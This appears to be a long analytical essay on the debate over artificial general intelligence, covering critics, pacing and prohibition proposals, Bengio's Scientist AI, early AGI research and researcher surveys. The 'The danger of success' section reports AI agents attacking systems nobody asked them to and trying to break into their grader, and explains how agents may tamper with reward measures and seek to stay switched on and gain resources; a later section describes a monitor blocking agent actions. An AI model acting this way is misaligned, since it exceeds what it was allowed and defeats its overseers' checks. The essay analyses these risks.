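*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes a more political accusation, that claims about AGI are “a cover for abandoning the current social contract”. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who also wrote the book *The AI Con*, argue that the promise of a machine that will solve everything lets powerful people avoid dealing with present problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of access to AGI, which he calls “universal basic compute”. Hanna and Bender think this assumes that a chance to direct a supercomputer would meet people's needs.

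They also partly blame promises of AGI for the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The ban never became law, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was among those who publicly fought it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei firmly believes that very powerful AI is coming, so this belief doesn't reliably lead people to oppose regulation.

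Schmidt's remark is a better example, because he weighs current emissions against a benefit with no date. To support the broader accusation, someone would have to find cases where officials cut programmes or dropped rules and gave AGI as the reason, and show that they wouldn't have done so anyway.

Predicting words has turned out to be a good foundation for writing software and for research mathematics, which weakens part of Hanna and Bender's case. They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words and scoffed at the idea that such a program could do science. Their point about accountability still holds, because a minister can use a machine to avoid responsibility however capable it is.

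### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no particular level of AI capability will suddenly transform the world, so a company's announcement of AGI shouldn't change anyone's plans. They don't deny that AI is becoming more capable. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Everyone could tell that the bomb worked, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

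It's hard to tell whether someone has built AGI because a system's abilities depend on what it can use and what people let it do. Language models are mediocre at chess, but one with internet access could download a chess program and beat anyone. A system that knows more medicine than any researcher can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the definition in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world, not a property of a system that anyone could test in a laboratory.

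They expect the effects to come slowly because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, though it lasted remarkably long.

Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI had no contractual effect, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But *AGI is not a milestone* allows for one exception. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If that sped up research without limit, its effects might be sudden in places, and they want early-warning systems for it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing “drastically faster” since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability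 to build the next generation of AI. This is the exception they allowed for, although they would add that hospitals and courts don't reorganise any faster because AI research has sped up.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most big decisions. A system that could make those decisions would seem to be AGI, or very close to it, whatever he calls it. This is a good reason not to call AI "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor do elsewhere, but it is a weaker objection to their forecast of slow change, which growth and employment figures will test. If systems that meet most definitions of AGI are on sale for five years and productivity stays near its old trend, their forecast will have been right.

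### The danger of success

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do. They think people can supervise even a very capable system, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so. Researchers who fear AGI think this supervision could fail.

Recent evidence for this view comes from what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that plan and act to reach a goal) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying,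 cheating and coordinating?*, treats such incidents as part of a longer history of AI systems acting in ways their designers didn't intend.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already explained why this might happen. Developers train agents by rewarding results, and an agent can get a high reward either by doing the task or by tampering with whatever measures success. Staying switched on and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even if nobody told it to. Neither problem requires the agent to be hostile to people, and both get worse as it becomes more capable, because it can find more ways to reach its goal.

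The incident counts against a neat separation of capability from power, since the agents went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. It isn't decisive, because better containment is a design choice of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and companies had good reason to improve it afterwards. If several generations of more capable agents caused fewer such incidents, and outsiders confirmed this in tests that the agents couldn't recognise as tests, that would be good evidence that developers can keep control. Incidents that became more serious with each generation, despite greater efforts to prevent them, would be good evidence of the opposite.

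Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, so they appeal to the precautionary principle, which recommends great caution when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. But caution can also do harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he's right, a long delay would mean more deaths from those diseases. Still, a delayed cure would help everyone who comes later, whereas extinction would be permanent. This favours waiting for better safety methods over both rushing ahead and giving up for good.

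### Scientist AI

Since he changed his mind about the risks, Bengio has worked on a way to get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LeCun's company raised about 25 times as much in its first round.

Bengio and colleagues call their proposed system Scientist AI. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would only answer questions.

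The system would have two main parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If a doctor asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, the system might reply that there was an 80 percent chance and explain why. It wouldn't run a trial or try to persuade anyone to take the drug. It could help design a trial, though, because a system that can estimate its own uncertainty can work out which experiment would be most informative.

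Ordinary language models start by imitating human text, and people write to persuade, to flatter and to protect themselves. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. If advertisers call a product safe in a thousand advertisements, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would treat the advertisements as evidence about the advertisers, and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

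Even a system that only makes predictions could influence the world, since an election forecast can change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training independent of what happens in the real world, so that it never learns to prefer answers for their consequences. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and others at LawZero and elsewhere argue formally that a system trained this way could predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

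They hope scientists would use Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build superintelligence more safely. It could also supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the patch causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block it if the probability was too high. People would have to set that limit carefully. If the rule allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and an agent took 10,000 independent actions, each just under the limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent.

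Bengio has refused to build generally intelligent autonomous agents, but not intelligent systems without autonomy, so whether he is still pursuing AGI depends on the definition. Scientist AI could never meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires “highly autonomous” systems, but it might score well on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure.

Anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues concede this and say that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards. Scientist AI would also be at a commercial disadvantage, because customers who want a job done will often prefer a system that does it to one that estimates probabilities.

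The proposal would be convincing if a trained system forecast as well as the leading models, became more accurate and no less honest with more computing power, and never slanted its answers to influence events, even when testers gave it every opportunity. The proposal would be in doubt if developers found that the system could compete only when they let it choose its own lines of inquiry in pursuit of a goal.

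### Calls to prohibit superintelligence or slow its arrival

Other people who fear that AGI research will succeed want governments to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". It has 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories. Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who are from opposing sides of US politics.

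A researcher could sign the statement and keep trying to build AGI, because the ban would apply only to superintelligence. When the statement came out, Mowshowitz thought any reasonable version of the ban would have little effect on AI development for the next few years (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). That prediction depends on a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence, which would disappear if AGI could quickly build its successors.

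Critics can fairly ask how scientists would reach a consensus on the safety of something nobody has built. Regulators of aircraft and drugs rely on tests of the actual product. The signatories would probably answer that this difficulty is their reason for caution. Their demand for public support also resembles the complaint by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that a few companies are choosing goals for everyone.

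Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made a milder request on July 28, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They worry that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down on its own, and that there is no way to coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

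The number of signatories later rose to 1,386. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are trying to build the systems they are worried about. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world was in "a deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

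Signing a letter is easy, so it doesn't show how many of these people would accept a slowdown that hurt their own company. Hanna and Bender would also be suspicious of the letter, because they regard hopes of a machine that saves humanity and fears of one that destroys it as two versions of the same myth, which makes the technology seem awe-inspiring. Their suspicion is reasonable for a sales pitch but less convincing for a request for tools that could hold back the signatories' own products.

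### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has gone further than most heads of AI companies in calling for a slowdown. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, so he thinks an extra year or two to study them would now be useful.

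In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, give the details:

| Principle | What companies or governments would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
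| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee |
| Speed limit | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models |
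| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of these principles. It works with embedded evaluators and is testing a 14-day wait before new models do research on improving later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, although Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

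Amodei's proposals would delay the arrival of more powerful AI, but he still builds frontier models and intends to continue. He calls a pause “both infeasible and undesirable”, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would mean more if Anthropic specified what would make it halt training, such as a particular kind of incident or a failed safety measure.

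His main argument for building is what he calls a "race to the top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so rivals who copied them would still be unsafe. He also thinks Anthropic's progress pushes rivals to go faster. Better evidence for the race to the top would be a rival adopting a costly safety practice after Anthropic did, without a law or a scandal to force it. If companies dropped such practices whenever they fell behind, that would be evidence against it.

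Bengio (2026) argues that researchers who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In his open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he tells former students and colleagues that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly agrees, having written in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Some critics want AGI sooner. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, calls Amodei's appeal for a slowdown “dubious” and the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone “extremely incorrect”.

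### If one company stops

People at AI companies most often reply to calls for refusal by saying that somebody else will build AGI anyway, perhaps less carefully. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. A gap this short helps Amodei's case, because a long pause by one company or country would mostly let others catch up. He would try to widen the gap by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and use some of the extra time for safety.

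Lifland agrees that the American lead is short, but he thinks an international agreement is the only adequate plan, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the race matters as much as either man thinks, because they expect the country that uses AI most effectively to gain the advantage, whoever builds AGI first.

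Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether to pause AI research now and, as he reads Amodei, whether good domestic choices could make the risk very small without an international agreement. Amodei does want the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, and he welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. If both governments accepted a limit on training and inspectors could verify compliance, it would be much harder to call a pause infeasible. If one of them agreed and then secretly trained a model above the limit, Amodei would have a much better reason to keep building.

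## The case for aiming at general intelligence

Long before Amodei and Lifland disagreed about how fast companies should build AGI, a few researchers argued that AI research should aim for general intelligence. They thought that building one special-purpose program after another would take far more work than necessary and would probably never lead to a general system.

### Nilsson's employment test

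In a 2005 article, Nilsson gave a better answer to the sponsors who had asked what his robot was going to do. He proposed an "employment test", in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His examples in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), taken from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, included computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, and marriage and family counsellor.

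One way to pass the test would be to write a separate program for every job. Nilsson rejected this in his article's abstract. He wanted “general-purpose, educable systems” that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Engineers would build in a limited set of abilities, including the ability to learn, and people would teach the system the rest. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts this proposal as a goal for the field.

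Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised program takes ten years of engineers' time for each job, while an educable system takes 5,000 years to build and one more year to learn each job. The educable system would take less time overall if it were used for at least 556 jobs.

| Jobs automated | Separate programs (engineer-years) | One educable system (engineer-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5,001 |
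| 100 | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| 1,500 | 15,000 | 6,500 |

With these figures, the educable system becomes cheaper at about 556 jobs. A sponsor who wants better sonar has one job in mind and should pay for a sonar program. The field as a whole might still do better with the general system, but no single sponsor has a reason to pay for it. That may partly explain why Nilsson found so little work on human-level AI in 2008.

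The employment test has some problems. A system that could do 90 percent of the work in every job would score zero if only whole jobs counted. The score also depends on whether evaluators count job titles or workers, since there are far more shop assistants than geographers. And employers may keep people on for reasons unrelated to ability, such as cost or law. Nilsson later changed the test to ask whether machines were able to automate the jobs, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Goertzel suggested a test that is probably easier, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

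### Eight objections

Supporters of AGI kept hearing the same objections. In the opening chapter of the 2006 AGI workshop's proceedings, published in 2007, Wang and Goertzel answered eight of them, which Wang lists in his online introduction:

1. AGI is impossible.
2. There is no such thing as general intelligence.
3. General-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones.
4. AGI is already included in current AI.
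5. It is too early to work on AGI.
6. AGI is nothing but hype.
7. AGI research is not fruitful.
8. AGI is dangerous.

People still make most of these arguments. Ng's remark about Mars meant that it was too early, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny that general intelligence exists.

Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with a perpetual motion machine in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Known physical laws strongly imply that nobody can build the machine, but no known law rules out AGI. Wang and Goertzel used "general" to mean that a system has “the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience”, not that it could solve everything.

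Pennachin and Goertzel also conceded much of what LeCun later said about people. They wrote that human intelligence is “not all that general”, and gave the example that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better in familiar social situations. They guessed that an AGI with limited resources would need specialised abilities too. So someone can agree with LeCun about people and still want AGI.

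They acknowledged that none of the approaches in their book had been “terribly successful yet”, and they warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are unreliable. This candor helps defend them against the charge of hype, but it doesn't show that the research was fruitful.

To the objection that AGI is dangerous, Wang replies that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and that solving the remaining safety problems requires faster research. This is the weakest of the replies because researchers now have capable models and need time to study them, which is the reason Amodei gives for slowing down.

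Wang told Emerj, a publisher of AI market research, that most AI researchers thought either that it was too soon to talk about real AGI or that somebody had to build all the parts first. Goertzel answered the first objection in the preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007). He thought researchers now had enough ideas and tools to design such systems in detail and make serious attempts at building them. As evidence he compared two books. The first, written mostly in 2002 and 2003, contained some early designs and mathematical theory that assumed almost unlimited computing power. The second reported experiments, including one in which his own system, Novamente, learned to play fetch in a simulated world.

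Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with people who thought researchers should wait for better computers. Faster machines make some hard problems easy, he argues, but any system will still face problems for which it has too little knowledge or time. He considers intelligence to be coping with that shortage, so researchers could study it on existing hardware.

Goertzel and Wang were right that people could start working on general intelligence, since Bengio's 2003 work on predicting words was a useful step and ran on the computers of the day. But Wang underestimated the importance of hardware. Nobody in 2007 could have trained a network anywhere near the size of today's language models, and that size has mattered a great deal. Ng also questioned whether a step would be productive, and teaching a simulated agent to play fetch doesn't settle that.

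Wang agrees that special-purpose systems are usually better at their own tasks, but he compares general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any given job, someone can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but no set of tools could replace hands. A general system is for problems that no ready-made tool fits, and its solutions only have to be good enough. He would therefore judge a system by how widely and quickly it can learn, not by what it can already do. Goldfeder and colleagues proposed much the same measure twenty years later as an alternative to AGI.

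Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, illustrates his point. Adams and colleagues say that moving its technology to insurance or a call centre would have taken a lot of reprogramming, as if a person needed brain surgery before starting each new kind of work. Wang's reply leaves open how much effort to put into generality, which depends on how often new problems come up. A factory welding robot may face the same problem for ten years, while a robot in a home kitchen will face a new one most days.

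The most interesting objection is that current AI already includes AGI, because it lets a vision researcher say that her work on vision is work on AGI. Wang answers that a specialised solution mixes general principles with tricks that only work in one field, and that separating them afterwards is very difficult, so combining such solutions won't produce a general one. He adds in his online introduction that AGI projects use many of the same techniques as mainstream AI, such as neural networks and logic, but that a general-purpose system requires very different design decisions. The vision researcher could fairly reply that she will find some general principles anyway, but that wouldn't show that her finished program would be useful inside a general system.

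### Why the parts might not add up

Suppose a household robot has one program for seeing and another for planning. The vision program reports probabilities, but the planner only accepts facts. If the vision program assigns a 90 percent probability to a cup being on the table, someone has to decide whether the planner should treat this as true. If it does, and a plan relies on six independent facts that are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all six are true is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. The planner can't account for this because it never receives the probabilities.

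Wang thinks this kind of mismatch is the main obstacle to joining separately built parts. Passing data between programs is easy, but the programs are built on different assumptions about the world. The number of possible mismatches also grows quickly as programs are added. Twelve programs form 66 pairs, any of which may have conflicting assumptions, but if all twelve connect only to a central system, there are 12 connections to get right. Wang proposed a general core of this sort, which would use specialised programs as tools, choose between them, check their results, and do its best by itself when no tool was suitable.

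He also doubts that anyone can build the parts of intelligence separately. He points out that people can grow a tree but can't make a single leaf on its own. If reasoning, learning and planning all come from one mechanism, it may be easier to reproduce the mechanism than to imitate any one of its effects.

Pennachin and Goertzel reached a similar view while building Novamente, which combined ideas from several branches of AI. They found that they had to reinvent most of those ideas to make them work together. They also thought that Japan's Fifth Generation project, an expensive attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, failed because it lacked a theory of mind. They disagreed with the many researchers who concluded from the project that trying to put everything together was a mistake.

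Wang distinguishes three strategies for building AGI:

| Strategy | Method | Main difficulty | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Build the functions separately, then connect them | Making different theories and techniques compatible | None |
| Integrated | Design the whole architecture, then the modules to fit it | Specifying and coordinating the functions | Soar, ACT-R, OpenCog |
| Unified | Start with one technique and extend it | Making one technique versatile enough | NARS, Cyc, ChatGPT |

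None of the 13 current projects on Wang's list follows the hybrid strategy, which a field of specialists would need to assemble AGI from finished parts. He chose the projects himself, so this is only modest evidence. Starting with the whole system is also risky. John Laird and Robert Wray, whose requirements for general systems Adams and colleagues adapted, warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest.

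Language models are the best evidence so far for Wang's side of this argument. Engineers trained one network to predict text, and it learned grammar, translation and facts together, without anyone building a separate program for each and connecting them. It also uses other programs as tools, as Wang's core was supposed to. But he expected the core to differ from every existing AI technique, and neural networks were already decades old when he wrote.

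### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), made a different argument in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over about seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He had two such methods in mind, search and learning.

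In each of Sutton's examples, methods based on search or learning beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Go researchers spent another twenty years trying to avoid search before programs that combined it with learning beat theirs. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that used features designed by people. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers' own expertise repeatedly mattered less than they had hoped.

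This can happen without anyone being foolish. Suppose a team's expert knowledge makes its program as good as a general method with ten times the computing power. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, the general method catches up in 2 × log₂(10) years, or a little under seven. The team's advantage would last through a doctoral student's project but be gone by the time she is up for promotion. This assumes that the team's program gains nothing from faster computers. Sutton thought that built-in knowledge tends to make a method more complicated and so less able to use them.

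But general methods are different from general systems, so Goldfeder and colleagues can accept Sutton's lesson and still prefer specialized systems. Sutton cites Deep Blue as a success, while Adams and colleagues use it as their standard example of narrow AI because it could only play chess.

The argument from general methods to general systems also assumes that tasks have something in common. The online essay *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI?* suggests that one system can reuse what it learns in one field in another, which saves computing power and may produce unforeseen abilities. It also proposes a "subtraction test": if separate narrow models could do everything that AGI promises, would we lose anything by not having AGI? By definition we would lose none of those abilities, so generality seems valuable only as a means. Whether it is a good means has changed over time. In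 a podcast quoted in *Does generality pay?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel observed that it was easier to make a system that played one Atari game well than one that played them all. That fairly described game-playing programs, but general models now lead in programming and mathematics.

Sutton's argument also conflicts with the older case for AGI. Wang, Pennachin and Goertzel all thought that a general system had to start from a sound theory of intelligence. Sutton wanted generality too, but he thought that researchers should stop building their theories of the mind into their systems.

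### Why the companies say they want AGI

The companies now pursuing AGI justify it more by its potential benefits than by arguments about research strategy. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. Google DeepMind wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) that AGI could help with medical diagnosis and education, and let small organisations take on problems that only large, rich ones can tackle today.

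Most of these benefits could also come from narrow systems, so they don't explain why anyone should want a general one. Amodei made a better case for generality in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He asked readers to think of AI in biology as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing people to run them.

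A general system can speed up research much more than a narrow tool can. If analysing data takes up a fifth of a research project, a perfect tool for it shortens the project by a fifth at most. Suppose instead that a general system does four fifths of the work ten times faster, and the remaining fifth is waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. The waiting soon becomes the main limit, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect less from AGI in medicine than Amodei does.

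OpenAI and Anthropic also cite influence as a reason. OpenAI states in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. It admitted that building such models could speed up the race. This is an argument for one company building AGI instead of another, and it has little force for someone who thinks nobody should build it yet.

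These documents come from companies that were raising or spending billions of dollars, and a single model that can be sold to lawyers, programmers and schools is an attractive product whether or not it benefits humanity. The documents are therefore better evidence of what the companies want people to believe than of why they continue to pursue general intelligence. The stated reasons may still be sincere. OpenAI's founders were talking about human-level AI when they had nothing to sell.

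### What the record supports

In June 2007 Wang listed 13 active AGI projects. Cyc's staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, in a logical language. CAM-Brain's designers planned to connect tens of thousands of small neural networks that they had evolved separately. AIXI was a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Soar and ACT-R were models of human thought with roots in psychology. Hierarchical Temporal Memory came closest to the idea behind language models, since its designers considered prediction central to intelligence, but they were trying to copy the structure of the brain's cortex.

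None of the 13 grew into the general systems that people use today. Goertzel wrote that year that the "AGI Winter" was thawing, and was confident that another volume in two or three years would show dramatic progress. When members of the community met in Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap, they found they had no clear starting point and no agreed destination. Adams and colleagues report that there were nearly as many designs as researchers.

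These researchers probably failed mainly because most of them believed they had to work out how a mind is organised before they could build one. OpenAI trained its GPT models without a settled theory of intelligence. In a passage that Wang quotes, it described GPT-4 as the latest milestone in its effort at “scaling up deep learning”. To their credit, Pennachin and Goertzel had allowed that AGI might come from methods “totally unrelated” to the ones in their book.

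The goal of building general intelligence held up better than the early designs for achieving it. A chapter by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in the 2007 proceedings collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, and three years later Legg co-founded DeepMind. People who had said that general systems were impossible, or that the research would never lead anywhere, were wrong about the goal, even where they were right about the projects of the time.

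Aiming at AGI is not a reliable way to make progress toward it. Most people who tried got nowhere, and we remember DeepMind and OpenAI because they succeeded. Even these two companies could not tell from the goal which research to pursue. DeepMind became famous for programs that played Atari games and Go. OpenAI spent much of its early effort on a team of programs for the video game *Dota 2* and on a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. The transformer came from Google researchers who were working on translation, which counts against Wang's claim that specialised work contributes little to general intelligence. He was right, though, that nobody would build AGI by combining finished translation programs.

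Aiming at AGI probably mattered most when a laboratory had to decide what to do with a promising but mediocre result. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and still did worse than specialised systems on many standard tests. A laboratory that only wanted the best system for translation or question answering could reasonably have dropped it. But GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI wanted AGI, so that breadth was a good reason to pay for a larger model.

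## How many researchers decline the goal, and what work gets done instead

OpenAI's decision to pay for models larger than GPT-3 made sense to people who wanted AGI, and such people seem to be a minority among AI researchers. It's hard to say how small a minority, because surveys have mostly asked researchers about their opinions, not about how they choose their projects.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted figures come from a survey that AAAI ran for its report on the future of AI research, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It drew 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, 53 percent were in North America, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical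 about language models achieving AGI* reported the main answers on AGI:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits comes before pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| Pursuing AGI directly comes first | 23% |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |
| Opposed to halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist | 70% |
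| If private companies build AGI, it should be publicly owned | 82% |

The best available measure of how many researchers decline the goal is the 77 percent who put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI. It's a poor measure, because a person can have both aims. An engineer at Anthropic could sincerely put that balance first and still spend the day training a frontier model. Hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance, so it is a little surprising that 23 percent still chose AGI.

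Most respondents also opposed halting research on AGI. Seventy-seven percent gave AGI a lower priority and 70 percent opposed a halt, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 47 percent held both views.

Probably well under 475 people answered the questions behind these percentages. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the 76 percent to all 475 respondents, but AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, 36 percent chose public perceptions of AI, and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. The percentages for AI agents, such as 29.34 and 68.86, are consistent with 167 respondents, and most of those for ethics and safety are consistent with 160. If a similar share chose the AGI theme, about 150 to 260 people answered its questions.

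The respondents chose to take the survey and then chose to answer the questions on this theme, so researchers with strong opinions about AGI, for or against, were presumably the most likely to answer. Brooks warns of the same bias in the answers to his own theme in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, his chapter of the AAAI report. If the sample had been random, even 150 answers would have been enough to establish a majority, because the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points.

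Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, uses the 76 percent as evidence that AGI isn't imminent. But the question was about a method and didn't mention a date. A researcher can think that scaling is insufficient and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year. Demis Hassabis held roughly these views in 2026.

The answers are also at least a year and a half old. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, for it to reach human-level reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described this as a call for a heavy dose of an older kind of AI. Language models have since contributed to research mathematics with a much smaller share of symbolic techniques, although a model that checks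 its work with a calculator or a proof checker does use some.

Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the study, gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on what scaling can do. She told IBM's magazine that people mean different things by AGI, and that if the term implies replacing people, “AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it” (Brodsky, *Beyond big models*).

### The University College London survey

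*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveys a much larger group. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations and 71 percent had doctorates. They worked in 92 countries, but the survey was only in English, and just 8 percent of those who named a country were in China.

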